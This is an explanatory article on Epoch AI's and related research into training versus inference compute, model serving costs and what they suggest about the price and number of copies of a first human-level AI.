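# Epoch AI's research on training and inference costs, and what it implies about the cost of the first human-level AI

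## Why the cost of running human-level AI matters, and how it relates to the cost of training

Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks how much computing power AI companies use, what it costs, and what the resulting systems can do. Since 2023 its researchers have studied the cost of running AI models as well as the cost of training them. Their work is relevant to whether an hour of a skilled person's work will cost far less or far more than that person's wage when an AI can first do it, though most of it does not address that question directly.

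Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), here means a system that can do roughly any task a professional does at a computer. If replacing an hour of human work with such a system cost a dollar, most employers would have a reason to switch at once, and the owner could run as many copies as the available chips allowed. A hundred million copies, each as productive as a typical worker, would come close to doubling the full-time workforce of the United States, which was about 135 million in 2024. The owner could also put copies to work on AI research, a field with perhaps tens of thousands of human researchers. If the same hour cost $1,000, the system would be impressive but have few customers. Its owner would run it on the handful of problems worth that price, and most of the economy would change little until the cost came down.

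### Terms, and three different costs

Researchers measure computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP a developer uses to create a model, which happens once. Inference compute is the FLOP needed each time someone uses the finished model. These quantities vary so widely that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so two orders of magnitude are a factor of one hundred. Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. A copy is one running instance of a model, working on one stream of tasks.

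The cost of running a model can mean any of three things. One is the cost of a single token. A standard language model uses about 2 FLOP per token for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, so it uses about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token.

The cost of a task is the cost per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses to finish it, including intermediate reasoning and abandoned attempts. This is the cost to compare with a human worker's wage. A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low price per task, because a model can use anywhere from a few hundred tokens to a few hundred million on a task.

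The total cost of running a model over its lifetime depends on how much people use it. An early forum post, *Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models*, notes that a single inference step takes far less computation than a training run, but that many steps together can account for most of the computation. Epoch's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) cites figures from Google's data centres, where inference accounted for 60% of machine-learning compute spending in three sampled weeks between 2019 and 2021.

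Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* makes a similar comparison for OpenAI. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said it generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers at the time trained their models on roughly 10 trillion tokens. Each token takes about three times as much compute in training as in inference, because training adds a backward pass that takes twice as much compute as the forward pass. Training therefore used as much compute as generating about 30 trillion tokens, close to the 36 trillion generated in a year. Epoch expects training and inference compute to stay within an order of magnitude of each other, because developers can shift compute from one to the other.

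Equal total spending on training and inference doesn't determine the cost of a task, though. A company that splits its budget evenly could sell a billion cheap answers or a thousand very expensive ones.

### The argument from reusing the training chips

The usual argument that human-level AI will be cheap starts from the hardware. Whoever trains a model must have the chips to do so, and can then use those chips to run it. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* contrasts AI models, which a developer can copy as often as it likes once they are trained, with people, who each have to be educated from scratch. Developers commonly train leading models on tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, but running one copy takes only a few dozen.

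Villalobos and Atkinson give a rule of thumb that the compute for one inference (producing one token) is roughly the square root of the compute for training, though this varies a good deal between models. Their example is GPT-3, which took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train and uses 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per inference. The square root of the training figure is about 5 × 10¹¹, so the rule overestimates GPT-3's inference compute by less than a factor of two.

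The square root comes from how developers size their models. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per training token: 2 for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass. A developer gets the best model for a given training budget by scaling parameters and training tokens in equal proportion. Training compute then grows with the square of the parameter count, while the cost of generating a token grows only in proportion to the parameter count. So a developer who spends a hundred times more on training gets a model whose tokens cost ten times more.

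GPT-3's training compute equals that of about 10¹² inferences, or a trillion tokens. At 10 tokens per second, a brisk pace for human speech or thought, one copy would take 10¹¹ seconds, or roughly 3,200 years, to produce that many. OpenAI trained the model in around 35 days, so the same chips could have run some 33,000 copies at once if they did arithmetic as efficiently when serving as when training. They are usually less efficient when serving, for reasons to do with memory. The rule also implies that a training run a hundred times larger, on correspondingly more chips, supports ten times as many copies, even though each copy takes ten times as much compute to run.

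Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, made this calculation for GPT-4 in 2023. He started from a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, which implies hardware that performs about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At 10¹² FLOP per token, that hardware could generate 3 million tokens per second, enough to run 300,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each. Assuming that each later generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the data, he got 3 million copies for the next generation and 30 million for the one after.

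Others used related arguments to reach large estimates of how many copies could run. Holden Karnofsky, also of Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2022 that the computing power used to create the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the cost per token of leading models would stay roughly flat, since OpenAI charged less for GPT-4 in 2024 than it had for GPT-3 at release. He expected many millions of copies, perhaps the equivalent of 100 million people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a developer could use its training resources to run millions of instances, each at 10 to 100 times human speed.

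A 2024 attempt to count the first AGIs, written for a course at the training organisation BlueDot Impact, compares three of these estimates (Davidson's, Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's) and adds its own. The formula is simple: available computing power, divided by what one AGI needs. For the top of the fraction it spreads the training run over 100 days, as Davidson did over 115. The results for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which the authors take from Epoch's projections for 2030, depend almost entirely on the bottom:

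| Assumption about running one AGI | Resulting number of AGIs |
|---|---|
| Cost per token rises in step with training compute, at GPT-3's ratio | about 8,000 to 90,000 |
| One AGI needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, an estimate for the human brain | about 22 million |
| Cost per token stays flat at GPT-4's level | about 6 billion |

The paper describes the assumption behind the lowest estimate as the least convincing of the three, and that assumption conflicts with the square-root rule. Even without the lowest estimate, the other two differ by a factor of more than 200. Knowing the size of the training run therefore tells us little unless we also know what it takes to run enough AI to do one worker's job.

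The company could also run copies on more chips than it used for training. If its AI could do any remote job, it could outbid most other customers for rented hardware, unless security rules or rival developers got in the way. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, an overview of its research, puts the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at just 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so there would be plenty to bid for. Renting more hardware might multiply the number of copies several times, but it wouldn't lower the cost of each one.

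### How much work one copy does

Most of these counts treat a copy that writes at an ordinary human pace as one worker. In 2020 there was enough hardware to run 33,000 copies of GPT-3, but they were not equivalent to 33,000 employees because GPT-3 could not do the jobs. A later model might be able to do a professional's job, but only by writing far more text as it tries an approach, checks it, abandons it and starts again. If it needs a thousand times more tokens than these counts are based on, the number of useful copies falls by the same factor. GPT-3's 3,200 copy-years would fall to 3.2, and the 22 million AGIs in the table to 22,000.

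The BlueDot count allows for this by including multipliers from 1 to 10,000, but it has no evidence for choosing between them. In his longer work on how fast AI might advance, Davidson also notes that the first AI able to do every task may need a huge amount of computation for each one, in which case the AGI workforce would start out smaller than the human one.

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) provides some evidence on the multiplier. It starts from a human thinking speed of about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day. At that rate, the paper's estimate of GPT-5's daily output, 19 trillion tokens, is equivalent to about 80 million workers. The paper then uses software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do and how long the same work takes people. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million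 tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such work needs 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

So the multiplier for GPT-5 on these tasks was roughly 3 to 33, far below a thousand. It can even be less than one, since GPT-5 can translate a text in far fewer tokens than a human translator's thoughts would fill. At $10 per million output tokens, the hour of software work cost $1 to $10, while Denain and colleagues put a software engineer's pay at $50 to $100 an hour, so GPT-5 was clearly cheaper for work it could do.

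At GPT-5's price, an engineer's hourly pay buys 5 to 10 million tokens. A person thinks about 30,000 tokens' worth in an hour, so the AI stops being cheaper than the engineer once it needs roughly 170 to 330 times as many tokens as a person to do the same work. If it needs a thousand times as many, doing an hour of human work costs $300. It also takes a single copy 35 days at 10 tokens per second, unless the copy runs faster or several can share the job.

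These are averages over tasks that GPT-5 could already do, and they may be a poor guide to tasks that a model can barely do. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, agrees with him that harder tasks often take more steps, and that a developer cannot spread the cost of those steps over more users as it can with the cost of training. The post imagines that the first AI able to rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 each time it does so, but argues that such prices fall quickly. A footnote adds that even a high initial price has to be compared with what people would charge for the same job.

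A newer reason to expect the first versions to be expensive comes from test-time scaling. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes models that keep improving when given far more compute for a task than they used on any task in training. If that holds for professional work, a developer could reach human level on some jobs early by paying more for each attempt. The first success would then cost whatever somebody was willing to pay, possibly well above a human worker's wage. This is an inference from Tillman's observation, and the high price would matter less if a cheaper model arrived soon afterwards.

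Estimates of how many agents the world's chips can run need the same caution. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) counts each continuously running session of a model as one agent, and compares agents with human workers only by hours worked.

### Epoch's publications on the subject

Epoch publishes formal reports and papers alongside shorter pieces. Its Data Insights, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), are brief, visual investigations of a single trend or metric. The posts in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates*, a weekly newsletter, give the views of their authors, which the institute as a whole does not necessarily endorse. Both the digital-workers estimate and the reply to Ord appeared there. The main works on inference and its cost, in order of date, are:

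- July 2023: Villalobos and Atkinson on trading training compute against inference compute.
- 2024: Epoch AI on how developers should divide compute between the two.
- 2025: Epoch AI's Data Insight on the falling price of language models.
- October 2025: Denain and colleagues on digital workers, in *Gradient Updates*.
- February 2026: Epoch AI's reply to Ord, in *Gradient Updates*.
- September 2026: *The plunging price of thought*, a report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman on the cost of a given level of performance.
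- October 2026: *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?*, a report by Jason Li.
- November 2026: *Inference Performance Index*, a report by Li on measuring how well chips run models.

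## How compute can be moved between training a model and running it

A developer can often get the same performance either by using more compute to train a model or by using more each time the model runs. In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson reviewed the main techniques for doing this and estimated how much of one kind of compute each technique could replace with the other. Their estimates give a rough idea of how early a developer could reach human-level performance by using more compute at inference, and how much that would add to the cost of a task.

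### The techniques and how far each one goes

In 2022, a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann found that developers get the best model from a fixed training budget by using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The team trained a model called Chinchilla this way. Overtraining means choosing a smaller model and training it on much more text. Training then costs more than necessary for a model of that quality, but each token the model generates costs less.

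Pruning also produces a smaller model. The developer removes the parameters that contribute least and trains the rest to make up for the loss.

Monte Carlo tree search adds compute at inference. DeepMind's Go programs used it to play out possible continuations before choosing a move. A weaker network can match a better one by searching longer, though this stops working as the network gets close to perfect play.

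With repeated sampling, the model produces many answers and a check selects the best. A computer can run a program against tests or verify a formal proof at almost no cost, so a developer can generate a million candidates and keep whichever passes. Villalobos and Atkinson expected that few economically important tasks could be checked this cheaply, with hacking and chip design as possible exceptions. Extra samples help much less when checking is expensive or a wrong answer does damage.

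Chain of thought means having the model write out intermediate steps before it answers. Villalobos and Atkinson gave no figure for it because in 2023 a model either did this or didn't, with no way to adjust the amount.

Epoch AI reproduces their estimates in *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. These are the largest exchanges they found at equal performance, in orders of magnitude (OOM):

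| Technique | Training compute | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 1.2 more | 0.7 less |
| Pruning | about 1 more | about 1 less |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 1.6 less | 1.6 more |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 3 less | 6 more |
| Repeated sampling, expensive checking | 1 less | 1.45 more |
| Chain of thought | no estimate | no estimate |

Overtraining can cut the compute a model needs per token to a fifth if the developer uses 16 times as much compute for training. When checking answers takes a lot of compute, sampling cuts training compute by a factor of ten but requires 28 times as much inference compute.

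A developer can push most of these techniques further, but each additional saving in one kind of compute takes a larger increase in the other. Villalobos and Atkinson stop counting a trade as efficient once saving another 1% of one kind takes more than 6% extra of the other.

The cut-off probably explains a discrepancy in their figures for overtraining. In a summary of the work, they say that 2 OOM of extra training saves 1 OOM of inference, while the full report says that 1.2 OOM saves 0.7. We can check this with the Chinchilla team's formula, which predicts a model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) as E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. Starting from the model that needs the least training compute to reach a given loss, the formula implies that cutting N by 0.8 OOM takes about 1.2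 OOM more training compute, and the rate reaches 6 to 1 at almost exactly that point. Cutting N by 0.9 OOM takes 2 OOM more. The summary's figure therefore looks like a rounded version of a point beyond the cut-off, and 1.2 for 0.7 is the better guide to what a developer would do.

Independent work supports overtraining, at least in moderation. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) calculated which model needs the least total compute for a given quality and expected use. A developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model, and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens in its lifetime, would use the least compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data, which cuts the total by 17%. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice has 13.6 billion parameters and cuts total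 compute by 28%.

Sardana and colleagues also trained 47 small models, with 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and found that quality kept improving throughout, though more slowly than scaling laws fitted at ordinary ratios predict. Only the smallest model, with 150 million parameters, was trained at 10,000. They saw no sign of a minimum size below which a model can't match a Chinchilla-style one. Under the Chinchilla formula, however, a model less than about a tenth of the training-optimal size never reaches the same loss as the training-optimal model, even though more data always improves it.

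### Combining techniques, and who gets the expensive version

Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that combining the techniques would realistically save 2–3 OOM, rather than the five or six that their individual savings of about 1 OOM each would add up to, because techniques that work by the same mechanism interfere with each other. Overtraining and pruning, for example, both remove parameters, and a developer can't remove the same parameters twice. Overtraining and tree search combine well, and Villalobos and Atkinson found at least one case in which the effects of two techniques added up in full. A third technique usually adds little. Tasks whose answers are easy to check are again the exception, with a combined range that might reach 6 OOM or more.

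How a company uses these techniques depends on how many people will use the model. Suppose 300 million people each send one query a day, and each query takes 1,000 tokens, for a total of 110 trillion tokens a year. Training a model of GPT-3's size following the Chinchilla scaling law takes 3.5 trillion tokens. Each token takes about three times as much compute in training as at inference, so training takes about a tenth as much compute as a year of use. The company would save money by overtraining a smaller model. A team that only wants to find out what a model can do doesn't have this reason to save on inference.

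Villalobos and Atkinson concluded that companies would tune widely sold products to run cheaply, and that much more capable versions could be used on a small scale, inside the company or by a few customers. On some tasks, such a version might match a model trained with 100 times more compute, which is roughly the gap in training compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4. They warned that a regulator who looks only at the public product, or only at training compute, could miss the stronger version. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) also argues that a shift towards inference compute could have large effects on governance.

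Epoch doesn't apply this result to human-level AI, but one reading is that such AI would first appear in an expensive form. A developer whose model falls one generation short, or 2 OOM of training compute, could make up the difference with inference. Suppose an ordinary attempt at a task costs $2. If each OOM of training takes one OOM of inference to replace, the task would cost $200. At the rate for sampling with expensive checking, it would cost about $1,600. A later model trained with 100 times more compute might manage the task in one attempt. By the square-root rule, its tokens would cost perhaps ten times more, so the attempt would cost $20.

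This reading has two weaknesses. The techniques' ranges come from board games, programming contests and text prediction, and may not apply to a week of professional work. Developers have also used some of the available gains from extra inference compute since 2023. Language models then used little inference per answer, whereas reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in late 2024, routinely write long chains of thought. If the first human-level AI is already a reasoning model running near its useful limit, more inference compute may not make it much more capable.

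### A check on reasoning models

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested the exchange rate between training and inference compute on newer models. Ruiloba Portilla did the work as a fellow with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does not necessarily share the conclusions. The main comparison uses GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by training compute, averaged the ten best scores at each level of token use, and found how many tokens each group needed to score 70%. The group with more training compute needed 111,300 tokens, while a group with a tenth as much needed 1.6 million.

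Ruiloba Portilla calls this 1.4 OOM and says that it fits Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates, but the ratio of those two numbers is about 14, or 1.2 OOM. That ratio also measures tokens rather than compute. A model with a tenth of the training compute is usually smaller, and the square-root rule suggests that it uses about a third as much compute per token. On that assumption, it needs only about 4.5 times the inference compute, or 0.7 OOM, which would make inference a better substitute for training than either figure suggests.

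These numbers are rough, because the training compute of most closed models is estimated and each group mixes models from different dates, so some of the difference may come from better methods. A cleaner comparison uses two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, the larger of which took nine times more compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that the larger model has the advantage on harder tests. If so, it would be harder to reach human level by training a small model and spending heavily on inference.

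Scores also levelled off after a certain number of tokens in every period Ruiloba Portilla examined, and the better-trained models scored higher at every token budget. The number of tokens at which scores levelled off generally grew over time. Tillman, by contrast, observed that some models keep improving with far more compute than they used in training. The two findings may be compatible, since Ruiloba Portilla looked at single benchmark runs and didn't cover repeated sampling.

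### How a developer should divide its compute

If a developer can trade training compute for inference compute and vice versa, it can look for the mix that uses the least compute in total. In Epoch's post on allocation, Ege Erdil gives the example of a lab that uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) for training and 100 for inference. If using ten times more compute for training lets the lab use ten times less for inference, it can use 10 zettaFLOP for each and give its users the same performance with a total of 20 instead of 101.

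The general result takes only a few lines. Let T be training compute and I the total inference compute, and suppose that β OOM more training saves α OOM of inference. Moving a distance t along this tradeoff changes the total to

T × 10^(βt) + I × 10^(−αt).

If the lab's mix already minimizes the total, a small move in either direction can't reduce it, so the slope of this expression at t = 0 must be zero. That gives βT = αI. Training's share of the total, T/(T + I), is therefore α/(α + β), and inference's share is β/(α + β).

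Erdil's worked example has β = 1 and α = 2, so using ten times more training compute cuts inference compute by a factor of 100. A lab with 300 zettaFLOP might split it evenly, with 150 for training and 150 for inference. If it raises training by 0.1 orders of magnitude (OOM), to 189, it can cut inference by 0.2 OOM, to 95, and the total falls to about 283 at the same performance. Under the formula, the best split puts two thirds into training, or 200 for training and 100 for inference. From there, the same change raises the total to 315, and the reverse change raises it to 317.

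For overtraining, β is 1.2 and α is 0.7, which gives 37% for training and 63% for inference. These values of α and β are averages over the technique's whole range, while the formula strictly needs the exchange rate at the lab's operating point. At the 6-to-1 cut-off, training's share would fall to one seventh. Still, one kind of compute can outweigh the other by a factor of ten only if the exchange rate is at least 10 to 1, and Erdil saw no evidence for rates that extreme.

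He thought the prediction was most likely to fail because labs can reach a point where they can no longer trade training compute for inference compute. A lab that has shrunk its model as far as it can, and still faces huge demand, will spend most of its compute on inference. He also left out several complications. Memory limits may slow inference more than training, future compute will be cheaper than present compute, and labs can't know in advance how many people will use a model.

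Splitting spending evenly between training and inference does not determine the cost of a task. With $1 billion for each, a developer could run a million tasks at $1,000 each or a billion tasks at $1 each.

The same reasoning does suggest how the cost should change with demand. If the exchange is even, and the developer doing a million tasks at $1,000 each expects a billion tasks of the same quality instead, its cheapest plan is to spend about $32 billion on training and $32 billion on inference. That lowers the inference cost per task to about $32, roughly a thirtieth of what it was, because the extra tasks justify paying for a better-trained model. Erdil doesn't state this result, but it follows from his assumptions. If the exchange holds over 1.5 OOM, an expensive first version could get cheaper simply because its developer expects enough customers to justify another training run.

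### Why more compute can produce disproportionately more output

Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* extends this tradeoff by assuming that twice as many copies of a model produce twice as much output, and that using x times more training compute always reduces the inference compute needed by a factor of x^c. Together, these assumptions imply that output is proportional to I × T^c, where I is inference compute and T is training compute. Epoch's earlier estimates of c were around 1, with considerable uncertainty.

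Suppose a company uses 10²⁶ FLOP for training and the same for inference. If it doubles inference alone, it runs twice as many copies and gets twice the output. If it doubles both, it runs twice as much inference on a model that produces twice as much per FLOP, so output quadruples. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. Human economies have a version of it too, since more researchers make everyone else more productive.

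For human-level AI, the formula implies that if c is 1, ten times more training compute would make a given task ten times cheaper to run. Larger models cost more per token, so the saving has to come from using far fewer tokens. Adjusted for token cost, the GPQA comparison implies that c is about 0.7, so ten times more training compute would make the task about 4.5 times cheaper.

The returns can't continue indefinitely, because no model can produce an original token with less than about one FLOP, and for any task there is some amount of training beyond which more doesn't help. Before that point, the argument only requires the tradeoff to work while training and inference compute stay within some fixed ratio of each other, which is easier to believe than that it works between extremes.

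### How AI companies actually divide their compute

More figures are now available to test Erdil's prediction of rough parity, but the result depends on what counts as training. Companies use most of their research and development (R&D) compute for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release, and only a small part for the final training run, which produces the model people use. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the final run's share for OpenAI and for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. The spending figures below come from Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI and its breakdown of the other three companies.

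| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Final runs as a share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 9.6% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | no estimate |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 12.3% |

The shares in the last column cover slightly different periods from the spending figures. Anthropic's figures are based on press reports, and Epoch calculated the inference spending from the company's reported revenue and gross margin of 40%. For OpenAI in 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the split between R&D and inference at roughly even, but Epoch assumes in its work on AI companies' profits that about 40% went to inference.

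Counting all R&D, OpenAI and Anthropic spent similar amounts on R&D and inference, and MiniMax's two amounts were within a factor of four. Z.ai spent about 20 times more on R&D than on inference, perhaps because it had few paying users yet. Counting only final training runs reverses the balance for OpenAI, which in 2024 spent nearly four times as much on inference as on those runs. Applying Denain and Wu's shares to MiniMax and Z.ai gives MiniMax about $32 million for final runs, slightly less than its inference spending, and Z.ai about $22 million, two and a half times its inference spending.

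All of the comparisons with final runs fall within a factor of ten, as Erdil expected. This only weakly supports his explanation, because companies could divide their spending this way for other reasons, such as how much money investors will put into research. It also isn't obvious which comparison is right, because experiments aren't part of training any particular model but help a company build models that are better or cheaper to run. The figures measure money rather than FLOP, and Denain and Wu note that chips tend to sit idle more during experiments than during a final run.

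OpenAI's 2025 figures could fit the prediction even less well. If final runs still took only a tenth of its R&D compute that year, an even split between R&D and inference would mean it spent ten times as much on inference as on final runs, which is at the edge of the range Erdil thought plausible. Epoch hasn't published an estimate of the share of R&D compute that went to final runs in 2025.

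## What it costs to serve a model on real hardware

Estimates of how many copies of a model could run on a developer's training chips usually count FLOP. But companies pay for chip time, and a chip serving a language model can spend much of that time waiting for data. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models how much chip time a token takes and how the cost depends on the speed each user receives.

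### One chip

To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory and do arithmetic with them. It can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the time per token. The chip can also serve many requests together, reading each parameter once for all of them. The number of requests it serves together is the batch size.

Let N be the number of parameters, p the bytes that each one occupies, and b the batch size. The chip reads B bytes and performs C FLOP per second. Erdil's formulas are then:

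- Time per token = the larger of pN/B (reading) and 2Nb/C (arithmetic)
- Chip time per token = time per token / b
- Best batch size = pC/(2B)

Reading the model's weights from memory takes the same time for any batch size, so adding requests to a batch doesn't slow it down until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Beyond that point, adding requests makes every user wait longer, and the cost per token stops falling.

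An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP and read 3.3 terabytes per second, and Erdil assumes that it rents for $2 an hour. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, takes up 16 gigabytes, which the chip reads in 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for each request's next token takes only 0.016 milliseconds, so the best batch size is about 300. At that size, each user gets about 200 tokens per second, and a million tokens cost about 0.9 cents. If the chip serves a single user, a million tokens cost $2.70.

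These are ideal figures, since real chips don't sustain their advertised speeds. The best batch size doesn't depend on N, so a much larger model also needs about 300 simultaneous requests to run efficiently on this kind of chip. The developer of an expensive new system might have too few customers to reach that number, unless each customer runs many copies.

### Many chips, and why speed costs money

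A developer can split a model across several chips so that each reads only part of it. The chips then have to combine their results several times in every layer, which takes time. With n chips, reading time falls in proportion to 1/n, but communication time grows roughly with the square root of n. Eventually, adding another chip slows the model down. In a simple version of Erdil's model of inference, Meta's Llama 3 8B runs fastest on 11 H100s, at 966 tokens per second.

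For large models, the shortest possible time per token is proportional to the number of layers to the power 2/3, multiplied by the number of parameters, N, to the power 1/3. The number of layers grows roughly as the fourth root of N, so the time per token grows as the square root of N. A model with 100 times as many parameters therefore generates tokens about a tenth as fast. Google's measurements fit this well. Its PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters took at least 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Starting from the smallest model's 4 milliseconds, the rule predicts 11 and 33 for the larger two.

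The simple version also implies that the fastest setup costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest. In practice the difference is much larger, because the chips have to exchange more data when the batch is bigger. A provider that wants more speed has to serve fewer users at once, so each user covers a larger share of the hardware cost.

Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites measurements from MLCommons, an industry group that runs hardware tests. An Nvidia Vera Rubin system serving 1,536 requests at once gave each user 32 tokens per second, and one serving five requests gave each user 161. Total output fell from about 48,900 tokens per second to 800. If both tests used the same number of chips, the tokens that arrived five times faster cost about 60 times as much each.

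Providers can get some speed more cheaply through speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the tokens up to the first one it rejects, using a rule that leaves the quality of the output unchanged. If it accepts each token with probability a, and the small model drafts k at a time, each pass yields (1 − aᵏ)/(1 − a) tokens on average. That is about 3.4 tokens when a is 80% and k is five. If the small model also takes a tenth as long per token as the large one, generation is about 2.2 times faster.

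Mixture-of-experts models reduce the arithmetic by dividing most of their parameters into groups, called experts, and using only a few experts for each token. But different tokens use different experts, so the chips still have to read almost the whole model to process a large batch. If each token uses one expert in 32 at random, a batch of 10 tokens uses about 27% of the experts and a batch of 100 uses about 96%. This makes these models cheap to run only when they serve many requests at once.

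### The cost of an hour of output

Erdil's full model accounts for these techniques, limits on communication between chips, and more realistic chip speeds. To decide how fast a provider would serve each model, he assumes that the value of a token to customers is proportional to generation speed raised to some power. A power of about 3 fits observed prices best, but the figures below use 4, which favours faster and more expensive service.

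| Model | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens | Cost per hour of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 107 | $0.27 | $0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | $1.31 | $0.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 | $1.10 | $0.46 |
| GPT-4 | 61 | $4.53 | $1.00 |

Erdil doesn't give hourly costs, but they can be calculated from his other two columns. At 61 tokens per second, a copy writes about 220,000 tokens an hour, which cost $0.29 for Llama 3.1 405B and $1 for GPT-4. These amounts cover only chip rental for output tokens with short contexts. The GPT-4 row also relies on a leaked description of the model's architecture.

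Serving cost depends heavily on the number format. The table's figures for Llama 3.1 405B are based on 8 bits per parameter, which lets it run on a single server with eight chips. At 16 bits, it needs 23 chips in Erdil's model and costs $7.33 per million tokens at a similar speed.

Erdil compared the model with prices and speeds that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis collected in 2024. Under the simple version of the model, the leading providers of Llama 3 8B and 70B ran within a factor of two of the maximum speed and charged less than twice the cost of the chips. Under the full version, the best provider of Llama 3 70B was faster than the limit for serving without speculative decoding, but within the limit for serving with it. The model also predicts that input tokens should cost about a third as much as output tokens, because a chip can process them in parallel, and OpenAI's prices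 for GPT-4o had that ratio. These comparisons are good evidence that the model is accurate for open models, whose providers compete on price, but weaker evidence for closed models, whose owners can charge more.

An hour of model output is also different from an hour of human work. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for software work that takes a human an hour. A copy running at 61 tokens per second would take between half an hour and four and a half hours to generate them. At the modelled cost of GPT-4, those tokens would cost between $0.45 and $4.53.

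More recent prices are somewhat higher. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), GPT-5.5 cost about $30 per million output tokens in May 2026 and ran at 30 to 35 tokens per second, so an hour of output cost $3 to $4. Epoch guesses that about half the price was gross margin.

The model also suggests a limit on how fast copies can work. Amodei expected them to run at 10 to 100 times human speed. If a person thinks at about 10 tokens per second, the top of that range is 1,000 tokens per second. In Erdil's full model, the highest speed for any of the large models on H100s is 215 tokens per second. Newer chips are faster, but Erdil found each of the two previous generations had raised speed at a given cost by only about 25%.

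### What raises the cost

Long contexts are expensive because a model stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written. Engineers call this store the KV cache, and the model reads all of it each time it generates a new token. A single read of the parameters can serve every user in a batch, but each user has a separate cache, so a bigger batch doesn't reduce the cache reading per user.

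Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, caches about 360 kilobytes for each token of context. With 100,000 tokens of context, it reads 36 gigabytes of cache for every token it generates. At $2 per chip-hour, these reads alone cost about $6 per million tokens. Speculative decoding can lower this cost by producing several tokens per read. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about 60 kilobytes per token, which makes long contexts roughly six times cheaper.

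Epoch AI's work on a compute crunch finds an even larger effect on newer hardware. A set of chips that can generate 20 billion tokens per second when each request has 8,000 tokens of input can generate only 500 million when each has 128,000, a fortieth as many. The drop is probably smaller for agents, because the estimate treats every request as new. An agent that works through a task in many steps can keep most of its cache from one step to the next, and SemiAnalysis, a research firm that measures chip performance, says real agent sessions involve a lot of this reuse. But the cache has to be stored somewhere. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius in which a server without extra storage spent 60% of its input processing on text it had already processed. Adding storage raised output per chip-hour by a factor of 3.7.

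A larger model costs more per token and runs more slowly. A model with ten times as many parameters, all used for every token, costs about ten times as much per token and produces about a third as many tokens per hour. Running it for an hour therefore costs about three times as much, and it gets less done in that hour unless it needs fewer tokens for the same work.

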